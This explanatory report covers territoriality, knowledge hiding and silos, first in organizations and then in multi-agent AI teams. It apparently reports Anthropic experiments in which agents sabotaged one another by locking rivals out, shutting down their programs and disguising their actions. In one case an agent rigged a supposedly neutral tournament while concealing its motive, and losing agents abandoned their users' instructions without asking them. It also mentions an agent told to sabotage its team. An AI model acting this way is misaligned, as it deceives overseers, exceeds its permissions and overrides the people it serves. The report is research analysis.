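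To estimate these quantities, the researchers asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once for the group and once in private. They don't claim that the private answer is what a model really believes. On their own hidden-profile task and on HiddenBench, the further a group's rate of suppressed disagreement was above the limit, the less the group gained from discussion. Agents suppressed disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. They also spoke up more readily when a single private fact clearly ruled out an option than when it only weakened the case for one.

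Sharing private answers is not enough if no agent reconsiders. When the researchers forced agents to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini's groups improved. The other three models in that test already gave the same answer in private and in public, so they had no hidden disagreement to reveal. Switching off a language model's step-by-step reasoning helped more, because the agents then adopted the majority's answer less often. The researchers' model of group discussion underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start, because it leaves out the facts, and one decisive clue can persuade a group faster than a slowly growing minority can.

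These results fit the prediction that an agent with its own evidence for the right option would help more reliably than one merely assigned to dissent, but they don't test it directly. Li and colleagues studied assigned dissenters, Mansuri and colleagues studied agents that actually disagreed, and nobody appears to have compared the two on the same tasks.

Making agents more receptive to a lone dissenter is also risky, because the dissenter may be wrong or dishonest. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage its team's ranking, the team's performance hardly suffered, probably because the others diluted the saboteur's opinion just as they had diluted the expert's. Anthropic makes the same point about trust in general, that an agent that believes one colleague over the rest of the group will find more hidden profiles but will also be easier to deceive.

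## Do people and AI agents guard their work as territory?

People guard files, ideas and roles that they feel are theirs, and the stronger that feeling, the more they tend to hide what they know. Teams of AI agents can look just as territorial, though this could happen without any sense of ownership. In experiments by Anthropic, some agents kept almost entirely to their own files, and others sabotaged agents that were changing the same program. Agents could do both simply to avoid conflicts or finish their tasks. Tests of whether language models favour what is "theirs" have had mixed results, and nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether a sense of ownership causes this behaviour.

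### How work comes to feel like "mine"

Maria's feeling that the backup job is hers is a case of psychological ownership. According to *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, by Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, people want to feel ownership because possessions help them express who they are and give them a place of their own. The feeling grows as people control a thing, get to know it intimately and invest themselves in it. Maria has done all three. Nobody else edits the script, only she knows why it locks the orders table for eleven minutes, and she gave up two weekends to write it.

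People can feel the same way about an idea. Pierce and colleagues cite observations from the 1930s of young children who thought that a nursery rhyme was theirs if they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without their permission.

Psychological ownership also has benefits. Employees who feel that a role is theirs are more satisfied and committed, according to *When Territoriality Meets Agency* (Gardner, Munyon and colleagues, 2016). Maria may get up at night to fix the backup because she thinks of it as hers. But Pierce and colleagues suspect that the same feeling can make a manager unwilling to share ideas and information.

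### Marking and defending

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of territorial marking and two kinds of defence.

| Behaviour | Workplace example | What Maria might do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-oriented marking, which expresses who someone is | Putting photos and decorations on a desk | Name the script after her dog |
| Control-oriented marking, which tells others that something is taken | Writing a name on an object meant for shared use | Write "ask Maria before editing" at the top |
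| Anticipatory defence, which prevents an intrusion | Setting a password so that the cleaning crew can't use a computer at night | Remove her colleagues' permission to edit |
| Reactionary defence, which responds to an intrusion | Slamming a door or filing a complaint | Undo a colleague's edit and complain to her manager |

*Claiming a corner at work* (2008) surveyed 663 office workers about their territorial behaviour, and their answers fitted a four-part measure acceptably well.

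How people react to an intrusion depends partly on what they think the intruder meant. *Reactions to Territorial Infringement* (Brown and Robinson, 2006) analysed accounts from 133 employees. The strength of a reaction varied with the type of intrusion and with how much the employee felt the thing was their own. Negative emotions and whether the employee thought the intrusion was deliberate both helped to explain the link with ownership. The 2011 version, which uses incidents that 125 employees described, focuses on anger as the step between an intrusion and a defence. People probably remember intrusions that angered them better than those that didn't, so these accounts may exaggerate how often anger follows.

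Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal whether someone is being territorial. Someone may set a password to guard a computer as territory or just for ordinary security. Gardner and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they asked 76 managers how they kept employees from leaving for another company. Encouragement and public praise were among the most common tactics, and only two of the 40 tactics that managers regularly used involved telling the rival employer to keep away. Managers who felt more strongly that their subordinates were "theirs" did more of this guarding, but an employee who received the praise would have no way of knowing that. Similarly, if an AI agent never touches its teammates' files, that alone doesn't show whether territoriality is the reason.

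### From ownership to hiding

Peng (2013), in *Why and when do people hide knowledge?*, surveyed knowledge workers in China in three rounds, with a final sample of 190. People who felt more strongly that their knowledge belonged to them hid more of it. Territoriality accounted for the whole link, since feeling ownership no longer predicted hiding once Peng controlled for it. If Maria feels that her knowledge of the backup is hers but isn't territorial about it, Peng's result gives no particular reason to expect her to hide it.

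Feeling ownership of knowledge led to hiding it, through territoriality, only among employees who felt little ownership of the organization. Gamble (2021), in *Why and When Do Employees Hide Knowledge?*, explains this by self-esteem, since employees who think of the company as their own feel valuable to it and want to benefit it. Gamble suggests involving employees in decisions and giving them shares in the company, and thinks open workspaces might reduce territoriality, but the survey did not test any of these remedies.

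*Antecedents and intervention mechanisms* reports the same path, from a sense of ownership to territoriality to hiding knowledge, among 417 people in Chinese research and development teams. Two studies have now found this pattern, but both rely on surveys in one country. Even though the questions were asked in several rounds, the causes may run in a different order from the answers. A person who has turned away questions for years may come to see the knowledge as his own because he is the only one who has it.

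Self-interest could also produce much of this pattern. Gamble points out that specialist knowledge gives an employee bargaining power and status. An employee could guard it for those benefits without feeling attached to it.

Marking an idea as one's own can make feedback on it less creative, even when the owner is happy to share it. Brown and Baer (2015), in *Protecting the turf*, asked people for feedback on someone else's idea. Fradera (2015), in *Help me out*, describes the first of their two experiments, in which 230 students at a university in Singapore commented on a plan to promote a restaurant. For some of them, the covering letter included the line, "I consider this to be my proposal, not yours." These students enjoyed the task less, which partly explained why their suggestions were less creative.

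In the second experiment, Brown and Baer first led American students to think of themselves as independent or as part of a larger group. The note again reduced creativity among students led to see themselves as independent, but increased it among the others. A possible reason, Fradera reports, is that people who value harmony find criticism uncomfortable and may feel freer to give it when the collaboration will clearly be short. That explanation is speculative, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume the harm is universal.

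These were students with no stake in the restaurant, whereas colleagues who need Maria's script to work might put up with her note. Still, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Marking territory stifles workplace creativity*, Baer says that even a mild claim of ownership, such as "I consider this to be my idea", can hurt collaboration.

### What would a territorial agent do?

Suppose an orchestrator assigns the payments file to one agent on a programming team. That agent is in much the same position as Maria. It controls the file if its teammates need its approval to make changes. It knows the file well because its context contains the code and the reasons for it. Its context also contains a record of the hours it spent writing and repairing the code, which is the closest an agent comes to investing itself in something.

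If psychological ownership carries over to AI agents, the agent should turn down some edits that would improve the program and be more protective of a file it wrote than of one it took over from a teammate. It might also label the file as its own, undo other agents' changes and leave questions about the code unanswered. Like the students in Singapore, its teammates might offer less useful suggestions once they see the label.

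The feeling should also be easy to erase in an agent. Maria will still think of the script as hers next month, but an agent that loses its record of writing the file has no basis for claiming it unless a note in the file names it as the author.

An agent that stays within its assigned file may just be following instructions, so this behavior does not confirm that it guards its work as territory. Rejecting a helpful edit would be much better evidence.

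### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and could use a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version.

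Each swarm consisted of copies of one model, and Anthropic compared five models.

| Model | How many changes did the swarm merge? | How did the agents divide the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | They worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its files |
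| Sonnet 5 | Most | Agents worked on more of the same files |

With 80 agents, the swarms of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them.

Anthropic's measure of code sharing starts with how much of a file other agents wrote. It then averages this over an agent's files and gives more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share itself. If *p* is the agent's own share of a file, its score is

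Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

where the sums run over all the files. For example, an agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another scores

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A simple average would give 0.5, because other agents wrote 10 percent of one file and 90 percent of the other. The weighting lowers the score because this agent did most of its work in the file it wrote almost alone. An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9.

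Anthropic's definition suggests that the measure's weights ignore file length, which would be a weakness. An agent that wrote all of a 20-line settings file and a tenth of a 10,000-line game engine would score only 0.08, even though 1,000 of its 1,020 lines are in a file it shared with others. Low scores could therefore partly reflect many small files that nobody else had reason to edit.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview probably kept to their own files because this makes merging easier. Two pull requests conflict when they start from the same version of a file and change the same lines in different ways. An agent then has to choose one change or rewrite the code, and the older models often abandoned the work instead. The risk grows quickly with the size of the swarm, since 10 agents form 45 pairs that could conflict and 80 agents form 3,160. If every agent has its own files, almost none of these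 pairs can conflict.

Anthropic describes agents that rarely worked on each other's files. Human programmers often divide their work in the same way, and this isn't usually considered territorial. Refusing edits, undoing them or warning teammates to keep out would be better signs that the agents were guarding their work, but Anthropic doesn't report any of these.

Sonnet 5's agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes, so an agent team can do both. However, its code sharing was high only compared with the other models, and all five scored low. It is also unclear whether sharing code led to a better game. All five models built poor games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players.

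Anthropic also varied the instructions. Some swarms could form whatever teams they liked, some received a list of teams such as programmers and play testers, and some had one agent as chief executive. These variations made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on these experiments, argues that the chief executive had no real authority, since it could not cancel work or control an official task list. The result therefore provides little evidence about an orchestrator that decides which agent may edit which file.

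### Three agents, one program

Another of Anthropic's experiments looks much more like a fight over territory. Three copies of the same model had to translate the software behind a web service from the programming language Python, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. All three worked on the same program on a fourth machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

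Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own versions and sabotaged the others by cutting off access, shutting down rival programs and disguising what they were doing. In one episode, Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against the risk that the conflict might otherwise never end.

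Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or without a settlement, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8 or of either Mythos model mostly ended within two hours. But some of the truces came after one agent had won by force, locking the others out before it let them back in and negotiated. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner.

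In many of the peaceful episodes, the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologized, removed the harmful code and asked a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by holding a tournament to see which version of the program performed best, rather than leaving the decision to a human. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing the test for that reason. After losing, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up control of the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

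A truce is therefore a poor measure of success. At most one of the three users could have the program in the language they wanted, and the agents had no authority to decide which one. Stopping to ask would have left that choice to the users. Anthropic counts both kinds of agreement as truces, so the 98 percent figure doesn't measure how often users lost out without being consulted.

The experiment can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice either. It was inspired by behaviour in real deployments, but the researchers gave the agents incompatible tasks. According to the commentary, the agents also had the administrator rights they needed to lock each other out, and these two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use. All the agents were Claude models, and those in each episode were copies of one another, which may have made them escalate in similar ways.

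### Ownership or ordinary goal pursuit?

The agents in the migration experiment behaved much like employees whose territory someone has invaded. They reacted to an intrusion they believed was deliberate, and they often calmed down once they understood that nobody meant any harm. Brown and Robinson likewise found that perceived intent affects how people react.

But an agent that is only trying to finish its task has good reasons to behave the same way. It can't deliver a Rust version if another agent keeps replacing it with TypeScript. Intent matters even to an agent that feels nothing, because an opponent who acts on purpose will probably come back, while an accident may never happen again. The timing also fits this explanation better. Psychological ownership grows with effort and familiarity, but the agents started fighting soon after they received a program they had not written. The losers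 of the tournaments then gave up the program politely, which would be surprising if they thought of it as theirs.

So neither experiment gives much reason to think the agents felt ownership. More direct evidence comes from tests of whether language models treat something differently because it is their own. One tests for the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. If someone would pay $3 for a mug but wants $7 to sell it, the effect is $4.

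Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, set lower prices when selling an object than when buying the same one, the reverse of what people do. Other reasoning models showed similar trends, and rewording the task did not restore the human pattern. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name fair prices rather than the prices that would benefit them most.

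This is evidence against a general attachment to possessions, but it may not apply to an agent's own work. The model only had to imagine owning the object and had never used it or worked on it, so it lacked the experiences that make Maria possessive.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) came closer by testing how models treat their own answers. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then either showed it the supposed answer of another language model, along with that model's accuracy, or told it that the answer was hidden. The first model could then change its answer. It could see its original answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

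Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't see its original answer and 13.1 percent when it could. This is the strongest sign of anything like ownership, though it could equally be a preference for consistency. People also tend to stick with their earlier choices, including choices about things nobody would call their property.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 75 percent sure of its answer, and another model that is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first model is right should fall to

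(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

It should therefore keep its answer, though with less confidence. The models tended to react to disagreement more strongly than this rule justifies. A territorial owner would probably defend its answer more firmly instead.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate the same code or action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. An agent with this bias might reject a teammate's edit because it overrates its own code, even if it isn't guarding the code as territory.

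### Knowing who owns what

An agent could also act territorially because it has learned how people usually assign ownership. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 property disputes to 108 people in China and to language models in 24 configurations. In one dispute, a smith has forged a sword from someone else's iron. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each.

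On average, matching a model's answer to a person's would mean moving about 30 of the 100 points, the same as for two people. The models agreed more with each other, differing by about 17 points. They tended to split ownership more evenly, while people more often gave most of it to one side.

The models differed from people in two ways that could matter for a team of programmers. First, when the material was gold instead of grass, people reduced the share they gave to the object's maker by 43 points, while models reduced it by only 21. If models treat code similarly, they may treat a file as belonging to the agent that wrote it, even when the team has a stronger claim.

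Models and people also responded differently to public recognition. When others recognized a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder about 16 points more than in disputes without such recognition, while people gave about 4 points less. A label such as "maintained by agent 3" might therefore lead other agents to leave a file alone because they take it to be agent 3's property, even if agent 3 does nothing to defend it.

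These comparisons are only suggestive, because the disputes differed in more than one way and Xiao and colleagues asked about objects, not code. A model can also identify what people consider fair without treating anything as its own.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would give an agent no reason to protect its work except that the work is its own. Researchers could have a team of agents build a program with one shared goal, put one agent in charge of a file, and let a teammate propose edits to it. Automatic tests that the agents can't see would show which edits improve the program.

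The crucial step is to show the agent the same file with the same history, attributed to the agent itself in half the runs and to a teammate in the other half. The agent then knows the same amount about the file in both cases, so it can't have a better technical reason to reject an edit in one case than in the other. Researchers could also vary what is at stake for the agent's task and how hard edits are to merge.

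| What the researchers change | If the agent feels ownership | If it pursues its goal | If it avoids conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record presents the file as its own or a teammate's | It rejects more good edits to "its" file | No difference | No difference |
| The edit helps or harms its task | It rejects some edits that help | It accepts edits that help and rejects those that harm | It avoids edits that would cause a dispute |
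| Software resolves conflicting edits automatically | It still guards its file | No difference, unless conflicts had delayed its task | It starts working on other agents' files |

If the agent rejects more good edits to "its" file, researchers must still rule out that it overrates its own code. They can test this by asking it to compare the old and new versions without saying who wrote either. An agent that still prefers its own code may have poor judgment. If it recognizes that the teammate's version is better but refuses the edit anyway, ownership becomes a more plausible explanation.

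Anthropic's migrations would also make a good test with one change. Halfway through, the user who wanted Rust could tell the Rust agent that the translation is no longer needed, and another agent would then replace the Rust version with its own. An agent that was only trying to finish the job would have no reason to object, but Maria might well object if her firm scrapped the backup script she spent two weekends writing.

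## How do silos form in organizations?

Silos form mainly because organizations divide up work. People talk mostly to others in the same specialty, report what their job requires and often don't know who elsewhere needs what they know. Silos can therefore form even when no one is deliberately withholding information. The same boundaries save people from consulting everyone about everything, so removing them would have a downside. When a firm does try to spread a good practice from one unit to another, poor understanding seems to be a bigger obstacle than unwillingness to share.

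### How divided work becomes divided knowledge

Specialists have different goals as well as different knowledge. In *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967), Lawrence and Lorsch compared six companies in one industry. Research staff worked towards long-term results, while sales and production staff dealt with immediate problems. The more departments differed, the harder they found it to work together, but the most successful companies combined large differences with close coordination.

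Maria works in a database group whose goal is a complete backup every Monday. An eleven-minute lock is harmless by that standard, and looks like a fault only to someone whose goal is to process payments.

A department may also shape what its members notice. In 1958, Dearborn and Simon asked 23 managers to read a case about a steel company and say which problem its new president should deal with first. According to Decide and Conquer's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, 83 percent of the sales executives named sales, compared with 29 percent of the others. There were only six sales executives, though, and later results are mixed. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995) found that the departments where top executives had worked did not affect which changes they perceived in their firms' environments. *The selective perception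 of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) traced disagreements between earlier studies to the procedures those studies used. Managers took a broader view when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. A sales manager asked to name only one problem may pick sales and still know about the others.

Assigned duties can keep people from reporting what they notice. *Executives' Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes a crew that inspected the ice on the space shuttle Challenger and its launch pad on the morning of its last flight. The crew noticed that the solid rocket boosters were very cold but didn't report it, because their job was to inspect the ice. A seal in one of the boosters failed in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

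Departments also develop their own terms. Maria's group might call the problem "lock contention", while the payments group calls it a "timeout". An engineer who searches the fault reports for "timeout" will then find nothing Maria's group has written. *Knowledge and Organization* points out that firms have a well-known difficulty moving knowledge from their own research labs to their own engineers.

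Reporting lines add places where a fact can get lost. Suppose news of the lock has to go from Maria to her manager, then to a director, the payments manager and a payments engineer. If each handoff succeeds with a probability of 0.8, the news reaches the engineer with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Starbuck and Milliken note that people pay more attention to messages from their superiors than from their subordinates, so the first two handoffs, which go upward, may be the most likely to fail.

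A reporting line can also give managers accurate answers from the wrong people. Managers at Facit, which made mechanical calculators, wanted to know how serious a threat electronic ones were, so they had their salesmen ask Facit's customers. Because anyone who had switched to electronic calculators was no longer a customer, the salesmen kept reporting that almost all customers preferred mechanical ones, even as the number of customers plummeted.

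Finally, finding out who knows something takes time. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, points out that one part of a firm can need knowledge that another part has without anyone realizing it. He had seen performance differ by as much as ten to one between otherwise comparable units. The call-center agents who sold more after structured meetings had faced the same problem on a smaller scale, even though the useful colleague sat only a few desks away.

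### What silos buy

A firm of 80 people contains 3,160 pairs who could talk to each other. If it forms eight groups of ten, there are 360 pairs within groups. If one contact person in each group also talks to the other seven contacts, the total is 388. Almost nine tenths of the possible conversations become unnecessary, provided the groups rarely need anything else from each other.

Organizations with silos are examples of what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The parts of such a system interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly, but not negligibly, between subsystems. One of Simon's examples is a building in which heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly through the walls. Over a few minutes, each room's temperature depends almost entirely on what happens inside it, but over a day the other rooms affect it too.

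Simon also explained why such systems survive disturbances, using two imaginary watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever someone interrupts him, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If each watchmaker has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, the first finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. The second finishes each unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent of the time. Groups in a firm get a similar benefit if a mistake or a change of plan in one group doesn't force the others to start over.

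The boundaries between groups also tend to reappear in what they build. This is Conway's law, after the programmer Melvin Conway, who argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organizations design systems that copy their own communication structure. He described an organization that assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

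Better evidence comes from MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, who in 2012 compared pairs of software products that did similar jobs, one written by a loosely connected group of developers and the other by a tightly connected group. In every pair, the loosely connected group's product was more modular, meaning that a change to one part affected fewer of the others. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies in 2016 and found that this match between the structure of an organization and the structure of its product is common but not universal. A product's structure can also affect who communicates, since people have less reason to talk if their parts of the product don't depend on each other.

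A silo therefore does little harm as long as the groups it separates do work that is really independent. In Maria's firm, however, the backup and the payment system look independent on the organization chart but use the same table. Simon's weak interactions are the dangerous ones here, because they are too rare for anyone to set up a regular conversation about them.

### Silos in billions of emails

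Zuzul, Pahnke and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Silos*, used the pandemic to study how communication within organizations changes. They analysed data on 362 billion email receipts in 4,361 organizations, each with at least 2,000 accounts. The data included senders and recipients but not the emails' contents. They left out emails with more than four recipients so that company-wide announcements would not count as conversation.

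Their measure of siloing is modularity. It compares the share of links that fall within groups with the share to expect if people kept the same number of links but formed them at random. For a network with *m* links, modularity is

*Q* = Σ [*k*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

where the sum runs over the groups, *k* is the number of links inside a group, and *d* is the number of links each member has, added up over the group. For email, each link counts according to the number of messages.

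Zuzul and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten people. Two members of the same group have a 50 percent chance of being in contact, and two people from different groups have a 15 percent chance. On average, that makes 45 links within groups and 15 between them, so

*Q* = 45/60 − 2 × (1/2)² = 0.25

If the chance of contact between groups falls to 5 percent, only 5 of those links remain, and *Q* rises to 45/50 − 0.5, or 0.40.

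In a real organization, software searches for the grouping of people that gives the highest score, so its groups may not match the official departments. Even a random network scores above zero this way, so changes in the score over time are more informative than any single score.

In January 2020, modularity was about the same as a year earlier, but by April it was clearly higher than in April 2019. It stayed higher through the year, even after governments lifted their emergency orders. The groups also became less stable, as people moved between them more often. Zuzul and colleagues call this combination "dynamic silos".

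The rise was widespread but small. Microsoft's score rose from 0.807 in February 2020 to 0.820 in March, when it sent its staff home. Between the same months of 2019, it rose by 0.001. The usual gap between organizations in Germany and Canada is about six times the 2020 increase. One of the seven Microsoft units the researchers examined became less siloed. Its members ran the company's control center during the crisis, and they cut contacts within their own group while keeping and forming contacts with others.

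Email data can exaggerate a change like this. Colleagues who used to talk across a desk may have started emailing each other, which would raise modularity even if nobody lost touch with another department. Email volume did rise in 2020. The researchers also can't separate the effects of remote work from the other effects of the pandemic.

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022) studied the emails, instant messages, calls and calendars of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States over the first half of 2020. Some of these employees had already worked remotely before the pandemic. All of them lived through the pandemic, but only those who had worked in the office had to change where they worked, so the researchers could compare the two groups to estimate the effect of company-wide remote work.

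"The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers" (Yang et al., 2022) found that company-wide remote work at Microsoft made the collaboration network more siloed, with fewer bridges between its parts. The share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter, and employees communicated less in real time. Nobody had asked them to stop talking to other departments, and they had no obvious new reason to hoard information.

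The two studies measured stability differently, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues looked at individual contacts and found that the network became more static. Zuzul and colleagues looked at which group the software assigned each person to, and a few changed contacts can move someone into a different group. The studies also used different comparisons and different kinds of messages.

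Both studies show that networks became more clustered, but they don't show that silos did damage, because neither dataset reveals whether anyone outside a group needed what its members knew. Zuzul and colleagues suggest that more modular communication might improve efficiency and trust within groups while making it harder to combine distant ideas, and they doubt that any one level of modularity is best.

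### Why good practices don't spread

Managers often blame jealousy, turf protection or poor incentives when one unit fails to learn from another. Szulanski tested this explanation with 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to transfer a practice, such as a way of developing software, between units of the same company. The eight companies included Chevron and AT&T Paradyne. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire to the unit that had the practice, one to the unit that wanted it and one to a third party.

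He then used canonical correlation, which combines the obstacles into one score and the difficulties of the transfer into another, choosing weights that make the two scores correlate as strongly as possible. The scores correlated at 0.87, and obstacles with larger weights contributed more to their combined score.

| Obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks the background to use the knowledge | 0.53 |
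| It is unclear why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The organization does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| The recipient doubts the source | 0.09 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient has trouble making new practices routine | −0.25 |

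In this table, the selfish hoarder would appear as a source that lacks motivation, which has the smallest weight. To explain the odd negative weight at the bottom, Szulanski suggests that units that are good at keeping up routines also have more trouble dropping their old ones.

The main analysis could use only 87 of the questionnaires, and only the three largest weights were stable enough to rely on. More seriously, the sample contains few failed or abandoned transfers, and it would miss the worst hoarders because a unit that refuses at the outset never begins a transfer. The companies also had to be keen on sharing practices to take part. Szulanski counts a distant relationship as a knowledge barrier, although units may be distant because they distrust each other.

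His results still make selfishness a poor default explanation when a company has decided to share knowledge and the transfer fails. Maria could send the payments group a full account of the backup job, but it would achieve little if nobody there knew what a table lock does, and a bonus for sending it would not help. Szulanski recommends improving units' ability to learn and building closer relationships between them.

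### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014, General Motors began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars because of a faulty ignition switch. The key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. When it did, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so many years, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses.

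The table follows his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), with details from Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, and MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

| Who or where | What they knew or what was on file |
|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the switch | It was far below GM's own specification; in 2006 he approved a stronger one under the same part number |
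| Engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 | The key could slip and stall a moving car |
| Dealers, from February 2005 | The car could stall, and customers should take unnecessary items off their key chains |
| An engineer working with the liability defence team, from 2007 | The airbag problems formed a pattern and stopped after the 2007 models |
| GM's electronic files, by 2007 | A state trooper's crash report that connected the switch to the airbags |

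The engineers who investigated the stalls did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key slipped, so they didn't treat the stalls as a safety problem. Committees debated whether a repair was worth its cost. Someone who had worked on the airbags could presumably have corrected them, but that person had little reason to speak up about a report of stalling.

GM had a committee of engineers from different vehicle systems who were supposed to recognize when a problem in one system affected another. In March 2005, it received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions" for the ignition switch problem, neither of which improved the switch itself. Bringing the specialists together was not enough, because they were treating the fault as a stall.

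The engineer working with the liability team later suspected a link to the ignition and wondered whether the switch had changed, but because of the part number, the records showed the same part in every model year. GM's staff did not understand that the switch had changed until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart switches from different years and compared them.

Silos explain some of these failures better than others. When colleagues asked the switch engineer in 2009 whether he had changed the part, he wrongly said he had not. Whatever his reason, that failure was different from colleagues not talking to each other. By 2011, GM staff also knew that the airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be responsible, yet the investigation dragged on. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which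 everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing, a problem that better communication between departments would not fix.

How much people knew is also disputed. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas in a letter that his report left out evidence that senior management had regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, ignorance about the airbags is a weaker excuse for the delay in 2005.

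Disaster inquiries have a more general weakness, which Starbuck and Milliken discuss in connection with Challenger. Investigators know the outcome, so they look for mistakes that lead to it. NASA staff had bent the same rules and ignored the same communication channels before successful flights, and nobody involved had called those actions mistakes. The GM case shows in detail how scattered facts can delay a recall, but facts are probably scattered in similar ways at many companies where nothing goes wrong.

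### What this predicts for AI agents

If agents resemble people in this respect, their communication should follow their assigned group boundaries, even when they need facts from outside. Researchers can test this with a team in which every agent may message every other, by moving one agent to a different group without changing the task or the facts. If its messages shift to the new group although it still needs the same facts, the boundary is shaping its communication, whereas if it keeps writing to whoever has those facts, the work is shaping it.

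We also expect agents to share less useful information across group boundaries as a team grows, because each agent has more possible contacts and less idea which of them matter. The evidence from people is indirect, since the email studies follow organizations over time and don't test what happens when they grow. To measure the effect in agents, it is better to give one group a fixed number of facts that another group needs and count how many reach it than to track the share of messages that cross a boundary. In a team with two groups of five, five of an agent's nine teammates are outsiders, but with eight groups of ten, 70 of its 79 teammates are, so even messages sent at random would cross boundaries more often in the larger team.

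Bridging roles should help. To test this, researchers could add an agent whose only job is to carry information between groups, and compare the result with a team that gets an extra ordinary agent. The comparison would show whether any benefit comes just from having more agents. The example of GM's committee suggests that the bridging agent needs to know what each group's work depends on. An agent that knows payments have to write to the orders table has a reason to ask the database group what else uses that table on Monday nights.

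## What creates silos in teams of AI agents?

Silos form in teams of AI agents mainly because each agent has its own context, and most of what it reads never leaves that context. This can happen even when every agent is willing to share. A subagent sends its orchestrator a short summary, and the orchestrator can't tell what is missing. Agents that message each other directly may instead misunderstand each other or hand in an answer before they have heard from everyone. Developers can reduce information loss by keeping the original record available and letting only one agent make changes. But no one seems to have tested whether dividing agents into groups makes them communicate less with other groups.

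### How the lock disappears

In the payment example, the subagent that reads about the lock leaves it out of its report. Suppose the orchestrator asked it only whether the database is healthy. The lock is one line in 40,000 tokens of logs, and backups often lock tables, so the subagent reports only on disk space, memory and error rates. The orchestrator rules out the database and sends another subagent to examine the network. That subagent has no reason to ask about locks. By then the first subagent has finished and its context is gone, so the lock is recorded only in the log.

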